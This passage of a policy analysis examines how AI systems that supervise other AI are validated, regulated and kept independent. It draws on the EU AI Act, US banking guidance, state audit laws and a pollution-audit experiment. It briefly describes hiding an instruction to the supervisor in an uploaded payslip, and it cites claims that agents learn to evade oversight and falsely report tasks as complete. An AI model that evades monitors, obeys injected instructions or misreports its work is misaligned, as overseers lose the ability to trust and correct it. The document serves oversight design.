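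The OCC has rescinded the 2021 statement, so anti-money-laundering systems that count as models fall under the general guidance. A simple rule about weekly cash deposits may now fall outside the definition of a model. The Bank Secrecy Act still requires independent testing of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, so the legal duty to test is firmer for these systems than for a supervisory AI that checks loans.

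### Access, employers and whose losses count

Banks are better equipped than most hospitals to oversee a supervisory AI. They have validators, regular visits from examiners, and an inventory of the models they use. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC envisages a similar inventory for AI, linking each use to its owner, provider, permissions and monitoring. If a bank also recorded the foundation model behind each system, it could quickly find every supervisory AI built on the same foundation model as the system it watches.

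This information is hard to get. The suppliers of the lending software and the supervisor may both rent the same model from a third company that has no contract with the bank. A bank may rely on such a provider without knowing it, according to National Law Review's analysis. The bank can ask for contract terms that give it the model's name and version, advance notice of changes and the right to run its own tests, but a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them.

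Even with a name and version, validators usually won't have a vendor model's training data or know how it works inside. In the April guidance, the agencies accept that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and development data. This may be impossible for a large language model, because the firm selling the supervisor may not have that information either. Validators can still plant errors, sample outputs the supervisor passed, and compare the two systems' mistakes on the same cases without seeing inside the model. Their validation would be strong on outcomes analysis but weak on conceptual soundness, which makes it harder to predict how the supervisor will behave when the applicants or the economy change.

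Validators on the bank's staff share an employer with the developers. They may report to a different executive, but both executives answer to a chief executive who may have promised investors savings from automation. In-house validators do have advantages, because they know the bank's products, can see customer files, and can repeat a test every month. An outside firm would be more independent of the developers, but the bank would usually pay it too. Examiners are independent of the bank, but they generally review the validators' work instead of repeating it. If the validators tested a monitoring model by planting only errors that were easy to catch, an examiner who reads their report may not notice.

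Validation may also overlook harm to applicants. The April guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and most of the agencies' examples are harms to the bank, such as financial losses and errors in its accounts. Suppose a wrongful approval costs a bank $8,000 on average and a wrongful refusal costs it $400 in lost profit. Validators who weighted misses by their cost to the bank would treat one missed wrongful approval as equal to 20 missed wrongful refusals. They might then approve a supervisor that catches nearly all wrongful approvals but few wrongful refusals. Fair-lending law prohibits discriminatory refusals, but a refusal can be wrong for other reasons, such as a misread payslip. To protect applicants as well as the bank, validators would have to report separately the share of wrongful refusals the supervisor catches and set a minimum for it.

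## What the EU AI Act and its standards require of a supervisory AI

A lender in the European Union will have to consider harm to applicants as well as its own losses, because the EU AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the duties in the 2024 Act concern AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

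Suppose a lender's credit-scoring AI handles 10,000 applications a month and refuses 2,000. A second AI reviews each refusal before the lender notifies the applicant, and sends doubtful ones to a loan officer. The Act has no category for an AI that supervises another, so the requirements for the second AI depend on which general category it fits.

### Classifying the second AI

The credit-scoring AI is high-risk. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original text of the Act, lists AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons, with an exception for detecting fraud. It does not list AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of companies.

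The second AI, the supervisor, is harder to classify. *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, part of the European Commission's draft guidelines, bases classification on the intended purpose that the provider specifies. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the lender. A lender that builds its own supervisor is both provider and deployer.

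| What the second AI does | Likely classification | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in one product with the credit-scoring AI | Part of the high-risk system | The vendor tests and documents the two together |
| Reassesses whether each refused applicant could repay | A high-risk system itself | Its own provider owes the full set of duties |
| Checks that each refusal letter states a reason | Probably not high-risk | Its provider records why, if it relies on an exemption |
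| Compares refusal rates between districts, without assessing individuals | Probably outside Annex III | Few duties of its own |

The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas from its high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. One exemption covers AI that detects deviations from earlier patterns of decisions, but it concerns decisions that people have already made, whereas a supervisory AI checks decisions made by another AI. No exemption covers a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. A supervisor usually has to make such an evaluation to recognise a wrongful refusal, so a useful supervisor is more likely to be high-risk.

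The second AI is almost certainly not a safety component. The Omnibus defines this in Article 3(14) as a component that fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A safety function has to prevent or reduce risks of that kind, whereas a wrongful refusal deprives the applicant of money or opportunity. Even if financial loss counted as harm to property, as a lawyer might argue, the second AI would not be high-risk under Article 6(1). The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that a safety component is high-risk under that article only if it belongs to a product that is covered by listed product laws and needs an outside assessment, and a loan is not such a product.

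The answer would be different in a hospital, because an AI that blocks dangerous doses has a safety function. If the heart agent were a medical device that needed outside assessment, its supervisor would be a safety component or itself a medical device. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety, but not AI whose failure would endanger health, so a vendor could not avoid the duties by calling a clinical supervisor a quality-control tool.

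Treating the lender's two AIs as one system can hide a poor supervisor. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 monthly refusals are wrong, and leave aside wrongful approvals. The pair decides 99.8 per cent of applications correctly if the supervisor catches 80 of the 100, and still 99.2 per cent if it catches only 20. The Act doesn't require the vendor to publish a separate figure for the supervisor.

If the supervisor comes from another company and becomes part of the high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires that company and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement unless they supply a general-purpose model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem that such agreements address, which is that developers know their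 models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and customers may not know those weaknesses. The provider could use the agreement to find out which foundation model the supervisor runs on. The Omnibus adds breaches of Article 25 to those that can bring a fine. Under the original Act, these fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Oversight by natural persons

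Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively during use. A supervisory AI is not a natural person, so it can only assist the human overseer. The first column of the table below summarises the abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the other two apply them to the loan example.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How a supervisory AI could help | What the person still has to do |
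|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Report a sudden rise in refusals | Decide whether something is wrong |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI | Present some cases without its own verdict | Form a view before reading the verdict |
| Interpret the output correctly | Point to the entries behind a refusal | Judge whether they justify it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Hold the refusal letter | Make the final decision |
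| Stop the system safely | Pause it when errors rise | Use a stop control that works without the supervisor |

A supervisory AI can also make over-reliance worse. A loan officer who sees two AIs agree has more reason to approve a refusal without reading the file, even though two language models often make the same mistake. Reed and colleagues warn that people who formally make the decision may just rubber-stamp what an AI proposes.

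For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A second AI could not replace either person. Mukundan and colleagues note that EU data protection law has its own safeguards for certain consequential automated decisions. Such a decision would still be automated if another AI reviewed it.

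The provider must meet Article 14. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the deployer's duties to carry out oversight measures as minimal. A vendor could therefore supply a good review screen that a lender then staffs with one overworked officer. For creditworthiness systems, the lender has an extra duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work.

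### How far automated checks can count

Suppose the second AI catches 80 of the 100 wrongful refusals and raises 95 false alarms. Loan officers then review 175 refusals a month instead of 2,000, which at five minutes each takes about 15 hours instead of 167. The other 1,825 applicants, including 20 wrongly refused, receive a decision that no person has examined. Lawyers could disagree about whether this satisfies Article 14.

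The case for accepting it starts from the wording of Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring a person who can override the system, not one who is present for every decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can exercise effective oversight in advance, such as by deciding which actions an agent may take alone. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a person would meet the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. The article itself allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and requires those measures to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

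The case against relies on the overseer's power to disregard the output "in any particular situation". An officer who never sees 1,825 refusals cannot use this power on them. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents. Nannini and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, add that agents may learn in training to evade oversight even when their instructions forbid it. They also cite findings that deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying records contradicted them. A supervisor that relied on such reports would pass the false information to the officer. Manheim and Homewood object more generally that the Act assumes, without offering evidence, that human oversight works.

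The wording favours the first view. The biometric rule requires people to confirm each decision, and legislators could have required the same for loans. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and officers who rely on the supervisory AI to find doubtful cases can correct only the errors it finds. A lender that adopts the first view therefore needs good evidence of the supervisory AI's sensitivity. Its officers should also review a random sample of the refusals the supervisory AI passed, and applicants should have an easy way to reach someone who can reverse a decision. The courts have not had to settle the question, because the article does not yet apply to high-risk systems.

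Regulators would also need a way to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes practical checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. That check would not show whether the operator would know when to take control.

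### Accuracy, logs and monitoring without numbers

Article 15, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article sets no minimum and does not prescribe the metrics. If 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, the provider of a supervisor that approves every refusal could declare 95 per cent accuracy. A regulator might not consider that appropriate.

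Articles 9 and 10 also help a little. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The provider still chooses the thresholds, but can't move them after seeing the results. Article 10 requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure. A provider that trained the supervisor on refusals that loan officers later reversed would have to explain why a reversal is a good sign that the refusal was wrong.

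Article 15 also allows providers to make a system robust through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and a vendor might present a supervisory AI as such a backup. But the article does not require the backup to fail on different cases from the main system. A supervisor built on the same foundation model as the credit-scoring AI could count as redundancy even if it missed half of that system's errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in these provisions.

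A supervisory AI can also be attacked. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that an attacker who compromised the component that approves an agent's actions could get prohibited actions approved. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to the supervisor in an uploaded payslip. Article 15 requires protection against attempts to alter a high-risk system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses, but it sets no measurable level for this either.

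Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 specifies the logs' contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. For a loan decision, it does not expressly require the log to contain the supervisor's verdict, its score or the version of the model that produced them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends recording what an agent did, what the checking system decided and which version of the rules was in force. Without such a record, nobody could later work out why the supervisor approved a particular refusal.

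Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. A lender could keep full logs, edit 20 embarrassing entries, and give the logs to a regulator who had no technical means of noticing. The editing would usually be unlawful, but evidence independence depends on whether someone would detect it.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs in use. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which is the closest the Act comes to addressing a supervisor and the system it monitors. A provider could use this analysis to count the errors the two systems share, but the article does not require that count. It also does not set a minimum sample of outputs the supervisor passed or a level of missed errors that triggers action. The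 Omnibus replaced a planned binding template with Commission guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for credit scoring.

Deployers must also monitor, but the Act treats a bank as meeting this duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. How well a bank monitors may therefore depend more on its financial supervisor than on the Act.

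### Who assesses conformity

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that the system's design and monitoring match that documentation. Nobody from outside has to test the supervisor before it handles applicants' refusals. By comparison, the functional-safety standards for process plants require at least an independent person to assess even the lowest level of safety function.

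Authorities can still investigate later. The national financial supervisor will usually be responsible for a bank's own credit-scoring AI. If a technology company builds a supervisory AI on its own general-purpose model and sells it to the bank, the Omnibus puts the company under the European Commission's AI Office. Neither authority would automatically see both systems, so they would have to share information to discover a fault common to both.

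Outside assessors are involved mainly in biometrics and regulated products. A provider of a biometric system can assess it internally only if the provider has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the AI Act's requirements. A supervisor that is a medical device, or part of one, follows the medical device procedure, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time.

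These assessors are notified bodies, organisations that a national authority has designated to judge whether products meet EU requirements. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use the high-risk systems, and it may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. It must also have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the work it contracts out.

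Notified bodies can examine training and test data where relevant, demand more tests, and run their own if the provider's are inadequate. If all other checks prove insufficient, they can ask for access to the trained model. The rules allow a notified body to use these powers to plant errors in a clinical supervisor's cases and to compare the supervisor's misses with the heart agent's mistakes, but they don't require it to do either.

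Article 31 covers organisational independence thoroughly but does not address technical independence. A notified body with no financial link to the provider could grade the supervisor's answers with an AI judge built on the same foundation model as the supervisor. The judge would tend to mark shared mistakes as correct, but the notified body would not have broken any of the independence rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar point about Article 43, which determines whether the provider or a notified body carries out the assessment but does not address shared technology or the integrity of records.

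The Omnibus also introduced codes that show which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. One covers generative AI and another covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. A body assessing Stanford's three-stage supervisor might need both, plus the codes for rule-based systems, conventional machine learning and medical devices. No code covers assessing how well one AI catches another's errors. Bodies that already assess medical devices can also assess compliance with the AI requirements for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

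### ISO/IEC 42006 and the missing standards

A supplier may offer a buyer a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for developing and using AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard governs the certifier's impartiality but does not address technical or evidence independence. The certificate also doesn't establish a supervisor's sensitivity, because a company can follow good procedures and still build a supervisor that misses a third of wrongful refusals.

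More specific requirements could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to use them, but under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a system that follows them is presumed to conform to the Act. A standard on accuracy could list the figures to report to show that accuracy is "appropriate". One on human oversight could set how many passed refusals a person has to sample. Manheim and Homewood worry that the Act leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is.

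The standards are late, and the Omnibus cites their delay, along with that of national authorities, as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Until the standards on accuracy and oversight are available, a provider of credit-scoring AI has to decide for itself what the articles require and whether it has complied.

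In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Mukundan and colleagues describe one part, MEASURE 2.5, which concerns showing that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. NIST's accompanying playbook divides validity into the same three questions as Mukundan and colleagues do. It also recommends consulting experts in the field, writing down assumptions, and responding when people use a system outside the conditions it was validated for. These recommendations would help a lender test a supervisory AI, but they do not specify how many errors to test or how many misses to accept.

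ISO/IEC's work is no more specific on this point. Its functional-safety guidance has no separate entry for an AI that guards another AI. A related ISO/IEC standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. That definition would cover many supervisors, but it is not a test of whether a system is one.

Neither the Act nor any of these documents sets a minimum sensitivity for an AI that supervises another, a limit on its false alarms, or a rule against sharing a foundation model with the monitored system. A buyer who wants those protections has to write them into the contract. When a provider buys the supervisor as a component, some of them would fit naturally in the written agreement under Article 25(4).

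### Systems already in use

Many credit-scoring systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027. The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

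Adding a supervisor that can hold refusals made by a lender's older credit-scoring AI might count as a significant change in design and bring the whole system under the Act. The lender may also become the provider of the credit-scoring AI if it adds the supervisor itself and the change counts as a substantial modification, which is broadly one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. A cautious legal department might therefore advise leaving the old system unsupervised. The Commission could remove this disincentive by stating in its guidelines when adding a supervisor counts as a significant change.

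Frequent updates can bring an older system under the Act. A lender that replaces the language model behind its credit-scoring AI in 2028 will find it hard to argue that the design is unchanged. Once a system is under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, providers can avoid repeating the assessment by describing planned changes in advance. A provider could commit in that description to retesting the supervisor's sensitivity after every update.

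Liability law will apply to some of these systems sooner. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that member states must adopt the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive will let courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient injured by a dose that a clinical supervisory AI approved might benefit from that presumption. An applicant who lost only the chance of a loan probably would not, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss.

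## Who appoints and pays the checker

The EU bars notified bodies from having a financial interest in the systems they assess, but a provider can usually choose which body to hire, and the provider pays the fees. Most auditors work on similar terms. If an auditor reports problems, the client can hire a more lenient one next year. An experiment on pollution audits in India measured how much this arrangement distorts reports and what changed when someone else chose and paid the auditors.

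### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently skipping measurements and inventing the results.

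The team worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, randomly dividing 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups.

| | 240 plants under the old system | 233 plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Spot checks | None until the end of the second year | Unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
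| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges did the spot checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never audited this class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at plants in both groups. Under the old system, the auditors had reported that about 84 per cent of readings met the legal limits, but only 56 per cent of the colleges' readings did, so roughly 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80 per cent.

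The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for dust in chimney gas were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that passed without looking too good.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower than the other group's. This figure is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends heavily on a few plants with extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

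The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator seldom punished other plants severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. A hospital that pays for an honest supervisory AI but ignores its flags should expect little benefit.

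### Why the parts cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into up to 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for meaningful estimates.

They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but faces no spot checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Spot checks deter little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

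When the accuracy reward began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the reward had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed between the two years could explain part of the jump.

The experiment shows that the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one.

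The old system was unusually weak because the regulator hardly used the audits. An industry with closer oversight would probably gain less from the same reform. Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the spot checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. For a hospital or regulator designing a similar scheme, the safest reading is that the reforms worked as a package and that the cheapest part might not work alone.

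### Independence in engineering and inspection standards

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on verifying and validating systems, divides a review team's independence into three parts. Technical independence means the reviewers did not help develop the system and form their own view of the problem it is meant to solve. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developers cannot end an unwelcome review by cutting its funding.

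Technical independence in the standard concerns people and their tools, so it doesn't mean that no models or data are shared. Under the standard, reviewers who share a tool with the developers should test it for faults that could hide faults in the system. Engineers had tools such as simulators in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a foundation model used by both a heart agent and its supervisor.

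By these definitions, Gujarat's old auditors were strong on technical independence, because they were separate companies with qualified staff, but weak on financial independence, because the plants controlled their income.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers organisations that inspect things such as lifts and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition sorts them into three types by their connection to what they inspect. The last column applies these types to testing a supervisory AI, which the standard does not discuss.

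| Type | Connection with the inspected items | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A | The body and the legal entity it belongs to do not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain them | A testing laboratory with no other business in clinical AI |
| B | A separate part of an organisation that does some of these things, inspecting only for that organisation | A hospital's own validation team |
| C | A body that may also design or supply them, but keeps those duties apart from inspection | A vendor's testing department that also serves customers |

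A company can still choose and pay the Type A body that inspects its equipment. Type A status therefore rules out many conflicts of interest but not this one, which the Gujarat experiment removed.

### The Illinois and California laws

Three American state laws from 2026 define independence for people who audit AI. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to undergo an annual audit from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audit. On 9 September California then enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate expert auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

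The Illinois column below is based on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The other two columns quote the enacted texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | Yes, for large frontier developers | None | None, but auditors must register from 2029 |
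| Ties to the client | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" | No "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to impair independence |
| Payment by the client | Allowed, but not conditional on the results | Allowed, but no terms that "condition any payment or the amount of any payment" on the results | "Reasonable compensation" allowed |
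| Competence | "demonstrated competence" | "sufficient technical expertise" | Staff with the "knowledge, skills, and abilities" the audit needs |

None of these laws specifically covers supervisory AI. SB 315 concerns audits of developers, and the California laws concern the designation and registration of auditors. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation", so software could not register as one.

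A registered auditor could still examine a supervisory AI. Both California laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" an organisation needs around its AI to comply with state law. If a hospital relied on a supervisory AI to meet such a law, the audit would probably cover it. An earlier draft of SB 813 described an audit of whether the AI met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording, however, an auditor might confirm that the hospital has a supervisory AI and follows its procedures without measuring how many errors the supervisor misses.

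SB 315 and SB 813 ban conditional payment, so a company cannot pay an auditor only for favorable findings. But an auditor that charges $200,000 a year regardless of its findings may still lose the next year's contract if it reports too many problems. All three laws let companies choose their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

The legislature also weakened AB 1405 before passing it. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company within 12 months of the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit", so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. The law still bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own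 independence rules instead.

An earlier draft of SB 813 gave developers some protection in court if an approved body had certified their AI. This would have made a favourable report worth much more to developers and given them more reason to look for a lenient body. The provision was removed, and under the enacted law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

Some of the provisions would work well in a hospital's contracts. AB 1405 forbids audits that would require auditors to "evaluate the auditor's own work", including systems they materially designed or operated. It also requires audit reports to describe gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Under SB 813, designated bodies must report changes in funding that affect their independence. Applicants must also list the technologies they propose to use, which could reveal that an auditor relies on the same foundation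 model as the system it audits. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois requires the developer to give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

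### Who controls a supervisory AI's settings

A supervisory AI has no fees to protect, but the company that sells it does, and people at that company or at the hospital choose the AI's settings. Even an honest outside test of the supervisor gives little assurance if the manager of the heart agent can change those settings afterward.

The most important setting is the threshold for flagging an output. In the earlier example, the supervisor flags 285 of the 300 serious errors in 10,000 outputs, along with 485 correct outputs. If the manager responsible for the heart agent thinks 770 flags are too many and raises the threshold, the supervisor might flag only 210 errors and 100 correct outputs. The share of flags that are real errors would rise from 37 to 68 per cent, and the clinicians would be happier. But the number of missed errors, which neither the manager nor the clinicians see, would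 rise from 15 to 90.

The manager may be right that clinicians cannot cope with 770 flags, but the decision should belong to someone who answers for patients' safety and not for the heart agent's costs, such as a safety committee that reports to the hospital's board. That committee should see how any proposed change would affect misses as well as flags. It also needs to control the supervisor's written instructions, because telling a language model to flag only clear-cut errors can have the same effect as raising the threshold.

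Somebody has to be able to switch the supervisor off, for example if a faulty update makes it block every prescription. But if staff in the example switch it off for even 5 per cent of outputs, and the heart agent carries on unsupervised, misses nearly double, from 15 to about 29. It is safer to stop the heart agent from changing prescriptions whenever the supervisor is off, so that clinicians have to approve its proposals. Staff then have no reason to switch the supervisor off just to save time.

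Who sees the flags first also matters. If flags go first to the team that runs the heart agent, that team can reclassify an embarrassing one as a false alarm before anyone else knows about it. IEEE 1012 addresses a similar problem by having reviewers report to developers and programme managers at the same time. A hospital can send each flag immediately to the treating clinician and copy it to the safety committee's records, so that the operating team can still dispute a flag but can't hide it.

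The Gujarat problem returns when the supervisor's contract comes up for renewal. If the head of automation decides whether to renew it, the vendor has a reason to keep that person satisfied, probably by raising fewer flags. The safety committee could decide instead, using the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity on planted errors that the vendor has not seen. A fixed term of several years would also help, as long as the hospital could still end the contract if the supervisor failed its tests.

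An outside assessor could verify these arrangements from the following documents.

| Question | Documents to request |
|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the supervisor's testers? | Appointment letter, fee agreement, the testers' income from the same vendor or hospital |
| Who can change thresholds or instructions? | List of access rights, dated log of changes, test results before and after each change |
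| Who can switch the supervisor off? | Shutdown log with names and reasons, list of decisions made while it was off |
| Who sees the flags first? | Routing settings, delivery times, record of dismissed flags and who dismissed them |
| Who renews the contract? | Renewal clause, committee minutes, the test report the committee used |
| Who owns and supplies each system? | Ownership records, subcontractor lists, names and versions of the foundation models |

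A written policy shows only what managers intended, so the assessor should compare it with the permissions in the software. For example, a policy may give the safety committee authority over threshold changes while six engineers at the vendor still have passwords that let them change the thresholds.

### When one vendor sells both systems

Suppose a hospital buys the heart agent and its supervisor from the same vendor, paying $1 million a year for the agent and $100,000 for the supervisor. Every correct flag is evidence against the vendor's more valuable product. If accurate flagging raised the chance of losing the larger contract by more than 10 percentage points, the vendor would expect to lose more than the supervisor brings in. This could affect the supervisor even if no one at the vendor acts dishonestly, because engineers may get more time to reduce its false alarms than to look for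 errors it misses.

A single vendor is also more likely to build both systems on one foundation model, train them on the same records and update them on the same day. If the supervisor comes free with the agent, the hospital has no separate budget for it that could go to another vendor, and replacing the supervisor may mean replacing the agent too.

When a hospital buys both systems from one company, the company's engineers can give the supervisor information that an outsider might never get, such as how uncertain the heart agent was about a dose. They can also repair a faulty connection between the two systems without arguing over who is responsible. A bundled supervisor may therefore catch more errors than a separate one, and a hospital should test it before rejecting it.

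The hospital should treat the vendor's supervisor as the vendor's quality control and arrange for someone else to test it. The contract can let the hospital set the thresholds, send flags directly to the hospital's records, and price the supervisor separately from the system it supervises, so that the hospital can replace one without losing the other. Under a rule like AB 1405's ban on self-review, the vendor's own test results could not serve as independent evidence that the supervisor works.

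### The costs of separation and some partial remedies

Strict separation costs money. The fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the spot checks cost extra. The old fee was low partly because it did not cover a complete audit, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of independence. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about pollution's harm. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a supervisory AI, and a small hospital may not be able to afford both a second vendor and an outside tester.

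The need for expertise also limits who can do the checking. Testing a clinical supervisor requires people who understand both heart failure and language models, and many of them will have worked for the companies they would be testing. A rule that excluded all of them could leave a hospital with testers who have no conflicts of interest but do not recognise a dangerous dose. This is an argument for time limits, like the one in AB 1405, over permanent bans.

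Outside testers also lack local knowledge. A hospital's own staff may know that one clinic records weights in pounds, or that a laboratory's potassium results arrive a day late, but a visiting tester could easily miss the errors that result. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest assigning financial auditors to a client for longer than a year when they need time to learn its books.

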